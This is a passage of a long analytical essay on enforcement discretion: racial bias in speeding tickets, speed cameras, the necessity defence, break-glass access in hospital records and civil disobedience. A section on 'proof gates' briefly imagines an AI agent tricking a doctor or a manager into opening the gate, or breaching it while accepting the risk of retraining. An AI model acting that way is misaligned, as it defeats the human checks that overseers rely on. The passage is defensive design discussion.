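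A police department that followed Davis's advice might announce that its officers ignore speeds up to 9 mph over the limit. It could publish the grounds for a warning, require a written reason for each one, and have a supervisor compare officers' decisions. An officer could still let off a driver whose wife had just died. In *Police Discretion* (1975), which drew on research in Chicago, Davis criticised the police for claiming to enforce every law while patrol officers quietly decided which ones to ignore. He thought senior officers should admit to selective enforcement and make the policy in public.

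### Who gets the discount in Florida

Goncalves and Mello (2021), in *A Few Bad Apples?*, found a way to measure bias in one of these choices, the speed that an officer writes on the ticket. In Florida the fine for driving 10 mph over the limit is about $75 higher than for 9 mph over. Highway Patrol tickets from 2005 to 2015 show a large pile at exactly 9 mph over and very few just above it. About a third of officers wrote tickets with no such pile, so it must have come from the other officers recording lower speeds to reduce the fine, not from drivers carefully staying below 10 mph over.

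Gigafact's *Is there evidence of racial disparities in traffic stops in Florida?* reports that officers wrote 34% of white drivers' tickets at the discounted speed of 9 mph over the limit, compared with 25% of minority drivers' tickets. That gap alone does not prove bias, because minority drivers might have been going faster, and the tickets do not record the radar reading.

Goncalves and Mello used the strict officers to solve this problem. At a given place and time, a driver's characteristics did not predict whether they would meet a strict or a lenient officer. The speeds on the strict officers' tickets therefore show how fast each group was driving, and any further gap among the lenient officers comes from how they treated drivers. In their 2018 working paper, they estimate that lenient officers were six percentage points more likely to give a white driver the discount, against a base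 rate of 45%. Within a given area, equal treatment by officers would have closed 83% of the racial gap in discounts, and differences in driving speed explained the other 17%.

In the published version, an estimated 42% of officers discriminated, and the most common pattern in the working paper was no discrimination. In a simulation, firing the most biased officers narrowed the gap only a little, while moving lenient officers to counties where they would meet more minority drivers removed nearly all of it. Such reassignment is close to what Davis had in mind, because a supervisor changes who exercises discretion without taking it away, but nobody has tested it on real roads.

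The bias here was entirely in who received leniency. The full fine for speeding is harder to defend when race helps decide who pays it, though defenders of leniency can reply that a driver who was speeding has no complaint about paying in full. The patrol already instructed officers in its training manuals to ignore race.

### Drivers at the same speed

A ticket database cannot show who sped without getting a ticket. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (Aggarwal et al., 2025) fills this gap with location data from 222,838 Florida drivers for Lyft, a ride-share company. The drivers' phones reported their position and speed every ten seconds, and the analysis covered 19.4 million of these reports. According to Lyft, the researchers matched the reports with the state's speeding records and identified each driver's race from what the driver had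 told election authorities.

Officers were 24 to 33% more likely, depending on the statistical method, to cite a minority driver than a white driver travelling at the same speed, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (2025). The researchers found no discernible difference in speeding behaviour between the groups. An officer who issues a citation has both stopped the driver and decided against a warning, so the figure probably combines bias in both decisions.

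The Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, cautions that the result may not hold for other drivers or other states. *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data* gives some support to that caution. It compared speeding stops with actual driving in ten American cities. On average, police made more stops in neighbourhoods with more non-white residents than driving explained, but the average was only just statistically significant. The disparity was large in Mesa, Arizona, and was reversed in Houston. The study compared neighbourhoods, so it could miss bias between drivers on the same street.

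Together, the Florida studies are a strong argument for machine enforcement. A driver's race doesn't affect a speed camera's measurement, and cameras avoid roadside stops, which can turn violent. Milder reforms have a poor record. Xu, Levinson and colleagues note in *Police stop more Black drivers, while speed cameras issue unbiased tickets* that training police about implicit bias seems to change officers' attitudes but not whom they stop, search or arrest. If officers tend to excuse influential drivers, those drivers have little reason to complain about a badly chosen limit, whereas cameras give them the same reason as everyone else.

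The evidence also weakens the general case for using discretion to correct rules when they give the wrong result. The simple comparison of strict and discretionary enforcement in the discussion of equity assumed that an official judges everyone with equal accuracy, which was probably not true in Florida.

### Are Chicago's cameras impartial?

Xu, Smart and colleagues (2024) used about 46 million trips recorded by mobile phones to estimate the racial make-up of drivers on Chicago's streets, then compared it with around 650,000 police stops and over 700,000 camera tickets from 2019 (University of Sydney, *Black drivers in Chicago more likely to be stopped by police*, 2024). On streets where half the drivers were Black, Black drivers accounted for 54% of speed-camera tickets and 70% of police stops. Cameras there therefore ticketed Black drivers at about 1.2 times the rate of other drivers,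 while police stopped them at about 2.3 times the rate.

The comparison is less exact than the Florida ones. UIC Today's *Black drivers stopped by police more than ticketed by speed cameras* explains that police reports give the driver's race, but for camera tickets the researchers had to infer it from the census tract of the address on the ticket. Police also stop drivers for reasons other than speeding, and in 2023 more than half of Chicago's stops were for number plates, registration or equipment. Some of the gap may reflect who can afford to fix a broken tail light, but that seems unlikely to explain all of it.

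ProPublica's January 2022 investigation, *Traffic Cameras in Chicago Disproportionately Ticket Black and Latino Motorists*, seems to contradict this result. It found that from 2015 to 2019, households in mostly Black ZIP codes received about four camera tickets each, more than twice the rate in mostly white ones. *Red-Light and Speed Cameras*, a study for the city by university researchers Sutton and Tilahun (2022), found a similar pattern. Tilahun later worked with Xu on the study that compares cameras with police.

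Both findings can be true because they use different denominators. Xu and colleagues compared tickets with the people driving on a street, while ProPublica compared them with the households in a neighbourhood. Sutton and Tilahun made both comparisons. They detected no significant difference in tickets per passing vehicle between cameras in mostly Black and mostly white areas, but mostly Black areas had more tickets per household, even after they adjusted for rough measures of how much people drive. A camera can apply the same rule to every passing car, and one neighbourhood's residents can still get more tickets because they pass more cameras, on roads where speeding is easier.

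Camera placement explains part of this. Chicago's cameras are spread fairly evenly between Black, Latino and white neighbourhoods, but some sites produce far more tickets than others. Red-light cameras within 350 feet of a freeway made up about 13% of the total but issued 32% of the tickets. These cameras make up 21% of the red-light cameras in mostly Black areas and about 10% in mostly white ones.

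Road design probably matters more for speeding. ProPublica's reporters visited two cameras on roads with a 30 mph limit. One is in a mostly Black neighbourhood, on a busy four-lane road beside a steel plant, with a pavement on only one side. The other is in a whiter, richer area, on a two-lane street where drivers have to steer round a pedestrian island. In 2020 the first camera issued 22,389 tickets for driving at least 11 mph over the limit, and the second issued five.

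All those drivers were speeding, so the camera recorded the offences correctly. But the city built a road that encourages people to drive fast and then fined them for it. Removing the camera might not help the neighbourhood, because Black Chicagoans die in traffic crashes at twice the rate of white residents, and Sutton and Tilahun estimate that speed cameras reduced injury crashes by 12% at the 101 sites they studied. Narrowing the road would protect people without fining anyone, though it costs money and takes longer.

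Flat fines add a further inequality after the ticket arrives. A $100 ticket can grow to $244 with late penalties. Residents of low-income areas incurred late fees on 46% of their tickets, compared with 17% in high-income areas, so the same offence often costs a poorer driver more. Sutton and Tilahun recommend income-based fines and a cap on late fees.

Cameras are fairly good at treating two drivers alike when they pass the same spot at the same speed, which officers did badly. The remaining unfairness comes from engineers, legislators and city officials who never meet the driver. This unfairness is easier to correct in one respect, because a council can cap late fees for everyone with a single vote, while a police chief has to change the habits of thousands of officers.

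### Keeping enforcement inefficient

Hartzog and colleagues object to automation on the grounds that legislators wrote most existing laws assuming that enforcement would be expensive and that officials would show some leniency. They argue that fully enforcing the same words therefore makes the law harsher than legislators intended. They divide enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, and propose that whoever automates one of these stages should deliberately preserve human judgement and delay in another. Iowa City drafted an ordinance under which an automated device could support a traffic ticket only if an officer was present, saw the offence and issued the ticket on the spot.

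Hartzog and colleagues write about laws in general, but fines show the problem most clearly. If *F* is the fine and *p* is the chance of detection, the expected cost of one breach is

$$pF$$

A $200 fine with a 1-in-100 chance of detection costs a driver an average of $2 per breach. If detection is certain, it costs $200. A commuter who speeds once on each of 250 working days would expect to pay $500 a year in the first case and $50,000 in the second. Real drivers would slow down long before paying that much, but the expected penalty per breach would still be a hundred times higher, though nobody voted to raise it.

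One reply is that the legislature can lower the fine. A $2 fine for every breach costs drivers the same on average as a $200 fine for one breach in a hundred, and it is fairer in some ways. Among people who speed a hundred times, about 37% would pay nothing under the $200 fine and the rest would pay $200 or more, whereas all of them would pay $200 in total under the $2 fine. The lower fine also limits the harm when the machine fines a driver wrongly, because the driver loses only $2.

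Certain detection also removes a racial difference in the average fine per breach. Suppose a white driver has a 1 in 100 chance of a ticket for each breach, and a minority driver's chance is 24 to 33% higher, as it was among the Lyft drivers. A $200 fine then costs the white driver $2 per breach on average and the minority driver $2.48 to $2.66.

For small fines this reply seems mostly right, and better than deliberately keeping enforcement patchy. But the new amount is hard to choose, because legislators rarely say what chance of detection they had in mind. They may have chosen $200 because it seemed right for someone who gets caught, or because they wanted more deterrence than the police could deliver. A $2 fine might also become a fee that richer drivers happily pay. Some penalties, such as a criminal record, can't be divided into smaller ones.

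Governments also have a financial reason to leave fines unchanged. Chicago's cameras already detect most of the speeding in front of them, and in 2021 the city lowered the threshold for its $35 tickets from 10 mph over the limit to 6 mph over. That year it issued more than 1.4 million of these tickets, worth about $50 million if everyone paid. The mayor's office defended the change by pointing to a sharp rise in traffic deaths.

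When a device stops people from breaking a rule, there is no fine to lower, so lawmakers who want to keep some of the old tolerance have to relax the rule itself, for example by setting speed limiters a few miles an hour above the posted limit.

### Human review that can only forgive

In a mixed design, the machine detects every breach, and a person can then cancel the penalty but cannot increase it or add a new one. This review can only help drivers, compared with enforcement by the machine alone.

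Some camera systems already work roughly like this, though the reviewers mostly check for errors rather than show leniency. In Modesto, California, a police officer checked about 40 red-light cases each morning and rejected about a fifth of them, usually because the photograph was poor or another vehicle blocked the view. Illinois law requires people to review every camera event, and in 2019 they found that only 28% of speed-camera events in Chicago were enforceable violations.

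Human review can bring bias back even if reviewers can only excuse drivers, because the Florida discount also only reduced penalties. Suppose a camera correctly detects 1,000 white and 1,000 minority drivers, and a reviewer excuses 45% of the white drivers and 39% of the minority drivers, a gap as large as Florida's. Then 550 white drivers and 610 minority drivers still get a fine. Nobody is worse off than under the camera alone, but minority drivers now pay 11% more fines than white drivers for the same conduct.

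A city can reduce this risk in error checking by hiding the driver's face, name and address from the reviewer. That works where the car's owner is liable, as in Chicago, but not in Modesto, where the officer had to match the driver's photograph to a licence record. It also works badly for decisions about leniency, because a reviewer cannot weigh someone's circumstances without learning about the person. If drivers explained their circumstances by letter, those with time, confidence and good English would probably be the most persuasive.

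Another option is to write the leniency into the rule. Chicago sends a warning, with no fine, for a vehicle's first speed-camera violation. About a fifth of the camera tickets that residents received from 2016 to 2019 were such warnings. No official chooses who deserves one, so there is no opportunity for favouritism. But a reckless driver gets the same warning as a distracted one, and a driver with a good excuse for a second offence gets no leniency.

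For cases that need a person, Davis's methods suit a camera system better than a patrol car because the system can record every breach it detects, including those a reviewer later forgives. Goncalves and Mello could not see stops that ended in a warning, and Aggarwal and colleagues needed a private company's location data to learn who had been speeding without a ticket. An agency with a full camera log could estimate drivers' race from their addresses, compare its reviewers with each other and publish the results, but someone would still have to act on them. Chicago officials knew of racial disparities in camera tickets by April 2020, but six months later the mayor proposed lowering the speed at which the cameras issue tickets.

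## Breaking a rule to prevent a greater harm

In many places, a driver who speeds to hospital with a bleeding passenger can raise the legal defence of necessity, arguing that breaking the rule prevented a greater harm, so she may not need a lenient officer. This defence resembles equity, except that the driver makes the exception herself, before any official has heard of the case.

### What a court asks

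Suppose a woman who lives alone in the hills has drunk most of a bottle of wine, and her blood alcohol is 0.10%, above the legal limit of 0.08%. Around midnight a wildfire crosses the ridge. Her phone is dead, her neighbours have left, and the fire is moving faster than she can walk. She drives ten kilometres to the nearest town, where the police stop her and charge her with drink-driving.

The best-known American version of the defence is section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code, a set of model criminal laws that the American Law Institute published in 1962. The section, which the encyclopedia entry *Justification* sets out, has four requirements:

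- She must believe that driving is necessary to avoid an evil to herself or someone else. She would fail this test if she knew that a fire crew was at her gate, ready to take her.
- That evil must be greater than the one the drink-driving law is meant to prevent. Her own opinion does not settle the matter. According to a textbook chapter, *§ 22.05. Model Penal Code*, the judge or jury makes this comparison at trial.
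- No other legal provision may deal with the specific situation. If the legislature had passed a rule about driving during evacuations, the court would apply that instead.
- It must not be plain that the legislature meant to exclude the justification.

People who help cause the emergency lose part of the defence. *Competing Harms*, in the Maine Revised Statutes, bars someone who recklessly caused the situation from pleading necessity to a crime for which recklessness is enough. If officials had told the woman at six o'clock to be ready to leave, and she opened the wine anyway, a jury might well call that reckless. If it did, and she had then killed a cyclist on the road, she would have no necessity defence to a charge of reckless killing.

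Section 34 of the German Criminal Code is stricter about the balance of harms. The American text requires only that the evil avoided be greater, but Section 34, as translated in the University of Nottingham's *Necessity*, requires that the interest protected "substantially" outweigh the one interfered with. The danger must also be imminent, there must be no other way to avert it, and the act must be an adequate means of doing so. The woman fleeing the fire should pass both tests, but someone who burned down a neighbour's €90,000 barn to save a €100,000 house might pass the American test and would probably fail the German one.

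The Model Penal Code is only a model. Hoffheimer found in *Codifying Necessity* that the federal government and most states have refused to enact any form of its defence, and that the states that did enact one added significant restrictions. The *Choice of evils* section of the Hawaii Revised Statutes, for example, requires the harm to be imminent. Courts can still recognise the defence without a statute, and some have.

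### Killing, protest and the bill for the damage

The most famous limit on the necessity defence comes from an English case of 1884, *R v Dudley and Stephens*. After their yacht sank, four sailors drifted in an open boat for nearly three weeks with almost no food or water. Dudley, with Stephens's agreement, killed the cabin boy, who was already very ill, and the three survivors ate him. A ship rescued them four days later. The court held that necessity does not justify killing an innocent person. Lord Coleridge asked who was to judge such a necessity, and by what measure anyone could compare the value of lives. He also noted that the men had chosen the weakest person in the boat. Dudley and Stephens were sentenced to death, but the Crown commuted the sentence to six months in prison.

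*Duress by threats in German law* explains that German law distinguishes necessity that justifies an act from necessity that only excuses the person who did it. When necessity only excuses, a court can accept that the act was wrong and still not punish the person.

*United States v. Schoon* (1991) set a different limit by closing the necessity defence to all indirect protest, meaning protest that breaks a law other than the one the protesters object to. Protesters against American aid to El Salvador had obstructed a tax office in Tucson, and a federal appeals court refused them the defence. The court reasoned that it could not count a policy Congress had lawfully adopted as a harm, that disrupting a tax office was unlikely to stop the killing in El Salvador, and that the protesters could always petition Congress.

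These limits also narrow the case against perfect enforcement. A machine that prevented only the killing of innocent people would not prevent anything that *Dudley and Stephens* allows.

A person may be justified in causing damage and still have to pay for it. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie* (1910), a steamship had finished unloading at a dock in Duluth when a violent storm began. The crew kept the ship tied up, replacing the ropes as they wore through, while the hull battered the dock. The Minnesota Supreme Court agreed that the crew had acted prudently, but made the shipowner pay the dock's owner $500. The ship was worth saving, but the court saw no reason why the dock's owner should pay for the damage.

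### A person acts and a court judges later

In all these cases somebody acted first and a court judged afterwards. The woman in the hills has to decide within a minute, at the risk that a jury will disagree. The jury has weeks and can examine evidence she could not, such as maps of the fire's path and records of when the phone network failed. The prospect of a trial also discourages her from using distant smoke as an excuse to drive home from a party.

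Now suppose her car measures her blood alcohol and will not start. In *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, Rich calls a government-mandated technology of this kind an "impossibility structure", because it makes a forbidden act practically impossible instead of punishing it. The necessity defence still exists, but it cannot help her because the car has stopped her from committing the offence. If she dies, her family might sue, but a court could at most award them money.

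The loss matters even where the legislature has rejected the defence, as many have. The woman did not check the law before she decided to drive, and in the first version of the story she was saved because the car started. Prosecutors can also drop a case like hers, and Rich notes that cases of beneficial lawbreaking typically end either that way or with a successful defence.

The obvious remedy is an emergency bypass. Rich considers one for a husband who is over the limit and is the only person available to drive his pregnant wife to hospital. He is cautious about it because such emergencies are very rare and people who have been drinking are bad at judging whether they are in one. A device without exceptions might also persuade the husband to stay sober. That seems fair to ask of a man whose child is due any day, but it seems too much to ask everyone who lives near a forest to stay sober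 in case of a wildfire.

Whether a bypass would save lives overall depends on how often people would lie to use it. Suppose that one drunken trip in 10,000 kills somebody, and that being able to drive away saves a life in one genuine emergency out of ten. A bypass then prevents more deaths than it causes as long as there are fewer than 1,000 false uses for every genuine emergency. People want to drive home drunk far more often than they need to escape a wildfire, so a bypass with no penalty for lying could easily exceed that ratio. One that called the police, and led to a lying driver losing her licence, might stay well below it. Rich thinks abuse is likely even with those penalties.

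### Breaking the glass in hospital records

Hospitals have much more experience of this trade-off than carmakers do. A doctor who cannot open a patient's record may treat the patient wrongly, but if all staff can open every record, some may read about their neighbours. Røstad's doctoral thesis *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009) argues that care is too unpredictable for strict access rules, so clinicians must be able to bypass them in an emergency.

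Engineers call the usual bypass "break-glass" access, after the fire alarm behind a pane of glass. A user whose request is refused sees a warning and a prompt for a reason. Anyone who enters one can open the record, and the system logs who opened it, when and why. Someone may later check the log and punish misuse. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, an alert automatically triggers a detailed audit, and staff who had no good reason to look can lose their jobs, according to *VUMC warns employees about inappropriately accessing EHR systems* in Becker's Hospital Review.

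Dean Povey, a computer scientist, named the general idea in *Optimistic Security* (1999). Conventional access control is pessimistic, because it refuses whatever nobody has approved beforehand. Povey proposed to assume that most requests are legitimate, let users exceed their normal permissions, and rely on people outside the system to deal with abuse. For this to be safe, the system must identify its users, record what they do and be able to undo it, and users must face penalties for abuse. Hospital records fit this scheme imperfectly, because an administrator can reverse a false entry but can't undo the breach of privacy when a curious colleague reads a patient's diagnosis.

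*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined Norwegian hospital access logs and found that staff used exceptional access too often and too widely for it to count as exceptional. The log was also too large to audit for misuse. *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a Norwegian master's thesis on access to patient records, gives figures from Røstad's research at eight hospitals. In one month, staff used the ordinary exception, which requires them to state a reason, 54,096 times, or 17% of all the times they opened a record. Even at two minutes each, checking those entries would keep about eleven people busy full-time, and two minutes is hardly enough to find out whether a nurse was really treating a patient.

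The same hospitals had a second kind of access for real emergencies, whose Norwegian name comes from the necessity defence. Staff used it only 67 times that month, about once for every 800 uses of the ordinary exception. A supervisor could look into 67 cases properly. Some of the 54,096 ordinary exceptions may also have been emergencies, if staff in a hurry picked the easier button, but most seem to have made up for access rules that did not fit how hospitals work. Better rules would have left a log short enough to read.

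A Portuguese study supports this. By law, only certain specialists may read genetic reports, and in 2009 a large hospital in Porto added break-glass access to enforce this restriction. In *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues counted 5,608 attempts by people outside the authorised group up to the end of 2012. They went ahead in 55% of cases and gave up at the warning in the rest. Of those who went ahead, 40% claimed urgency. One of the heaviest users gave that reason for 134 of 137 overrides, which suggests a habit more than a run of emergencies. But about half of those who typed their own reason wrote that they were the patient's doctor and had ordered the test. If that was true, the list of authorised users should have included them.

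Nobody knows how many of the people who gave up were snooping and how many needed the report. Logging can deter both groups. Hystad cites a survey of 395 Norwegian doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers by Andresen and Aasland (2008), in which 17.6% admitted reading a record without a professional reason. Another 5.1% said they had at least once avoided reading something they should have read because the system would log their access.

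Review after the event is often the weakest part of an emergency access system. In OAIC's *Handling of personal information*, an assessment of emergency access to Australia's national health records by the country's privacy regulator, fewer than 13% of survey respondents reviewed the access logs. Only 5% gave no authorised reason for using emergency access, which is reassuring, though the answers were self-reported. Software can reduce the number of cases to review. Hystad describes a trial at two Oslo hospitals in which software scored about 7.3 million openings of records for unusual patterns and picked out 150, of which managers followed up 29. It is harder to say how many improper openings the software missed, and Hedda, Malin and colleagues (2018) note in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* that little research has examined how well auditing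 rules detect misuse.

### Emergencies at a proof gate

Hystad, citing Røstad, observes that most safety-critical systems refuse access when in doubt, while a hospital has to allow it. A proof gate refuses. It could allow for emergencies in three main ways, which can be tested on the example of the hospital whose gate blocks the transfer of a patient's records to an unlisted clinic.

The hospital could write an emergency clause into the specification. If *L* is the list of approved keys and *E* is a condition that a program can check, the rule becomes

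$$\text{allow}(a) \iff \text{key}(\text{recipient}(a)) \in L \ \text{ or } \ E(a)$$

For example, *E* might require a doctor's signed declaration of an emergency and a recipient with a clinic's licence. This causes almost no delay, and the gate can still prove that every message meets the rule. But it works only for emergencies that somebody foresaw. If a flood forces the hospital to move its patients to a sports hall staffed by army medics, the recipient has no clinic licence and the gate stays shut. Also, the verifier can check that a doctor's key signed the declaration, but not that anyone is ill, so a thief with the key, or an AI agent that has tricked the doctor, could open the gate at will.

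A human override works much better in the flood, because the manager on duty can understand a situation that no drafter foresaw. She also sees the request before the records leave, which matters when nobody can recall them. But reviewing the 892 refusals in the earlier invented example would take 74 hours at five minutes each, and the patient has to wait if the manager is asleep. Even when she is awake, she may start approving everything, or an advanced AI may talk her into it, as Tegmark and Omohundro fear.

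The third design is the closest to the necessity defence. The gate allows the breach at once, records it, and leaves people to judge it later. This deals with both the flood and the sleeping manager, but much depends on who may declare the emergency. A named nurse has a job and a licence to lose, and the Norwegian and Portuguese evidence suggests that she will mostly use the power for her work, perhaps too casually. If the AI system itself may declare the emergency, the deterrent largely disappears. Its developers can retrain or withdraw it, but a system with bad aims might accept that risk for one successful breach, so the gate no longer guarantees much.

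*Vincent* also suggests that the hospital could send the records and still owe compensation to any patient whose privacy was harmed, even if sending them was right. Its managers would then have a reason to keep both emergencies and leaks rare, and the patient would not have to prove fault.

For medical records, letting a nurse override the rule, with prompt review, seems the best of these options, because a missed operation is usually worse than a leak. For an order to a DNA synthesiser, a dangerous product could leave the building before anyone reads the log, so a person should approve the order first, even if this delays some legitimate research.

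The hardest cases involve acts that are both urgent and impossible to undo. Suppose an AI system controls a dam, and its specification forbids sudden large releases because people camp downstream. During a storm, the system calculates that unless it fully opens the gates, the dam will fail within two minutes and flood a town. Nobody foresaw this, nobody can reach an engineer in time, and no later review will help anyone who drowns. The designers have to decide beforehand which mistake they would rather the system make, without knowing whether anyone will be at the campsite.

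## Civil disobedience and the repair of unjust rules

The woman who drives drunk to escape a wildfire does not object to the drink-driving law, and would probably want the police to enforce it the next day. People who engage in civil disobedience break a law to change a law or policy for everyone. If they succeed, they correct the rule itself, whereas a necessity defence or a lenient officer relieves only one person.

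Calo doubts that this kind of protest can survive once a machine makes the forbidden act impossible. His post for Stanford CIS (2010) imagines Rosa Parks unable to reach the front of the bus, and the American writer Henry David Thoreau unable to refuse his tax because it is deducted from his pay. In reality, Thoreau refused for years to pay his poll tax in protest against slavery and the war with Mexico, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*. A constable took him to jail in 1846, and he later defended his refusal in a lecture that became a famous essay.

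### What counts as civil disobedience

The standard definition of civil disobedience comes from the American philosopher John Rawls, who described it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law that aims to change a law or policy. The protesters accept the legal penalty, which shows that they respect the legal system as a whole. In *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, Rawls compares the act to public speech and says that protesters give fair notice of it.

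He set three conditions for justifying civil disobedience. Protesters must oppose a serious and long-standing injustice, have good reason to think lawful methods will not work, and coordinate with other minorities who have similar grievances. He thought racial segregation was a clear enough injustice to qualify, but economic inequality was not.

Martin Luther King's "Letter from Birmingham Jail" (1963) is close to this in some ways. EBSCO's *Civil disobedience* quotes his view that someone who breaks an unjust law openly and lovingly, and accepts the penalty, expresses "the very highest respect for law". But King also wrote that direct action should create a crisis that forces the other side to negotiate. By 1968 he thought that appeals to conscience would fail without some coercive power behind them.

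The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes the wider views of two more recent philosophers. Kimberley Brownlee allows protesters to act in secret if they take responsibility afterwards, so she counts Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance as civil disobedience. She does not require nonviolence, but she rules out coercion. Candice Delmas keeps a narrower meaning of "civil" but argues that covert, evasive or even violent disobedience can also be justified. In her view, the usual reasons for obeying the law can also give people a duty to resist injustice.

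A system that detects every breach but prevents none would still let Rawls's protesters act, since they expect to be caught. But it would end much of the covert resistance that Delmas defends, such as hiding asylum seekers from the authorities. A system that prevents breaches can stop both kinds of disobedience. Critics of the fair-notice condition had already pointed out a small version of this problem, in which anti-nuclear activists announce that they will trespass on a military base and the authorities keep them out.

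### How Montgomery's bus law fell

Breaking a rule can help to correct it in four ways. It shows that people reject the rule, lets others see what life without it could be like, forces officials to enforce it in public, and creates a defendant who can challenge it in court. The campaign against segregated buses in Montgomery, Alabama, shows how these effects can work together, and that some matter less than one might expect.

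A city ordinance made Black passengers sit at the back of the bus and give up even those seats to white passengers once the front was full. On 1 December 1955, police arrested Parks for refusing to give up her seat. Jo Ann Robinson, who led a local women's organisation, then distributed 50,000 fliers calling for a one-day bus boycott, according to DocsTeach's *Judgment, Browder v. Gayle*. The boycott began on 5 December and lasted 381 days. It was much stronger evidence that Black residents rejected the law than Parks's refusal alone, but her arrest set it off. Police had arrested a schoolgirl, Claudette Colvin, for the same offence nine months earlier, and no boycott had followed.

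Parks's refusal to give up her seat gave the city hardly any experience of life without the rule, because the police took her off the bus. A sit-in at a whites-only lunch counter provides more, since people can see while it lasts that nothing terrible happens when Black and white customers sit together. In Montgomery, it mattered more that people saw the rule enforced. Officers had to arrest a respected woman for staying in her seat, and white residents answered the boycott with violence, including a bomb at King's house on 30 January 1956.

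Two days after the bombing, the lawyer Fred Gray filed *Browder v. Gayle*, the federal suit that ended bus segregation. Parks was not a plaintiff. Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Browder v. Gayle* explains that her own case was still in the courts, and the King Institute's *Browder v. Gayle, 352 U.S. 903* adds that Gray wanted the judges to decide only whether the segregation laws were constitutional. Colvin and three other women remained as plaintiffs after a fifth withdrew under pressure. A three-judge court ruled for them in June 1956, and the Supreme Court upheld the ruling in November.

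According to the *Browder* opinion, in an extract from Syracuse University, each plaintiff had either obeyed the law on the orders of a driver or the police, or been arrested and fined for refusing. A woman who had obeyed could therefore join the suit alongside one who had broken the law. This suggests that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes too far in saying that nobody can test a law's constitutionality in court without breaking it.

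### The same law with a gate on the bus

Preventing Parks's offence by machine would have been harder than Calo's example suggests. She refused to give up a seat she already had, and a lock on the front seats could not have removed her from it. The city would have needed something like a gate that reserved enough seats for white passengers and admitted Black passengers only to the rest, so that nobody would have had to ask Parks to stand.

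With such a gate, no Black passenger could have refused to give up a seat to a white passenger, and Robinson would have had no arrest to publicize in her fliers. The boycott would still have been possible, because the gate could not force anybody to ride the bus. The lawsuit would also have been possible, since the gate would have made thousands of passengers comply every day. The main loss would have been the event that brought people together and showed outsiders how the law worked. Black residents already knew that segregation on the buses was humiliating, but many white Americans perhaps needed an arrest to learn it.

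Protesters could also have used indirect disobedience, such as sitting in the road in front of the bus. Most philosophers accept such protest, because some unjust laws cannot be broken directly. A same-sex couple could not marry in defiance of a ban on same-sex marriage, because the law would not recognise the ceremony. The ban was close to a perfectly enforced rule, but American couples challenged it in court, and the Supreme Court ruled in their favour in 2015.

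This is probably the best evidence that a rule can be repaired even if nobody can break it. But indirect disobedience depends on other rules that people can still break. If machines also prevented trespass and obstruction of traffic, protesters would have far fewer options. Although a single speed limiter does little damage to protest, a city full of preventive machines might do serious damage, even if each one seemed harmless when the council approved it.

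### Custers's comparison with evolution

Dutch legal scholar Bart Custers makes a more general case against perfect enforcement in *The right to break the law* (2023). He argues that legal systems need deviation as species need genetic variation. Species with more variation tend to survive better because natural selection can favour the individuals that suit their environment. In law, he says, variation comes from disobedience, patchy enforcement and the discretion of officials and judges. Selection happens when lawmakers or courts abandon rules that no longer fit society's values. Perfect enforcement would remove the variation, so the law would become rigid and gradually lose public support.

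His main example is blasphemy laws, which many Western countries stopped enforcing in the 1970s and 1980s. Officials found that they could do without these laws before legislators in many of those countries repealed them.

The analogy has several weaknesses. Most mutations are harmful or useless, and Custers concedes that most deviations from law are not good either. A harmful mutation mainly hurts the animal that carries it, but a drunk driver may kill a cyclist. Custers also accepts that evolution does not always mean improvement. A rule can survive because it suits the people who make the law, as segregation suited Alabama's legislators.

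Unlike evolution, lawmaking is also deliberate. A legislature can copy a neighbouring state's law, run a pilot or set an expiry date. Existing Dutch laws change about every five years on average, according to figures Custers cites, and disobedience seems unlikely to cause most of those changes. His best answer is that the people who suffer most under an unfair law often have no fair way to change it. That was true in Montgomery, where few Black residents could vote.

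A breach gives lawmakers information about a rule, and this part of the argument seems to hold, although a breach does not itself change the rule as a mutation changes a gene. Rich similarly counts stifled discussion of the underlying rules among the drawbacks of making crime impossible. Machines could replace some of the lost information. A speed limiter could record how often drivers try to exceed each limit, much as the Porto hospital's log gave reason to think that the list of authorised doctors was too short. Such a record would probably understate opposition to the limits, because people stop trying when they never succeed. But lawmakers also learn little from secret breaches that are never discovered.

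Custers calls a right to break the law an oxymoron and does not want citizens to have one. He would let enforcement officers depart from a rule if they explain why. That could help a driver on the way to hospital, but it would have done little for Rosa Parks, because officers would not have had to explain enforcing the segregation law.

### AI enforcement and people who challenge the law

In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) considers what would happen if AI systems that generally outperform people took over law enforcement and made it perfect. He fears that people could no longer resist unjust laws, including through civil disobedience. Perfect enforcement could also obstruct lawful reform, because people who want to challenge a rule might be punished before a court could hear them.

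Enforcement was slow during the Montgomery bus boycott. A grand jury indicted King and dozens of others under a state law against boycotts, and a judge convicted King in March 1956, before the federal court had ruled on bus segregation. He appealed, and the boycott continued. If an automated system had fined every participant on the first morning and taken the money from their wages, few could have held out for 381 days.

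The obvious protection is for a court to suspend enforcement of a rule while it considers a challenge. This would work only if whoever controlled the AI obeyed the court, and Kolt, in a brief forecast, worries that companies or authoritarian governments could use such systems for their own ends. One of his examples, AI that polices online conversation, also weakens the common reply to critics of perfect enforcement that people can still speak against a rule they cannot break.

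### Other ways to change a rule

That reply is still a good one where speech is free, elections are fair and courts are independent. A driver who dislikes a speed limit can write to the council, vote against its members or sue. *Browder* and the same-sex marriage cases show that people can sometimes win in court without first breaking the law. But they need a higher law to appeal to, such as the American constitution, and someone to sue. Custers points out that when companies build rules into technology, people may not know who made a rule or even notice that it affects them.

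Defenders of strict enforcement can add that most lawbreakers are not like Parks. Kazeev and Phan (2026) make this point in *Position*, which argues that AI should not help its users break the law, a different issue from using AI to enforce it. They say most lawbreaking is self-interested and comes at other people's expense, as with fraud, theft and bribery. They give no figures, but the claim is hard to doubt.

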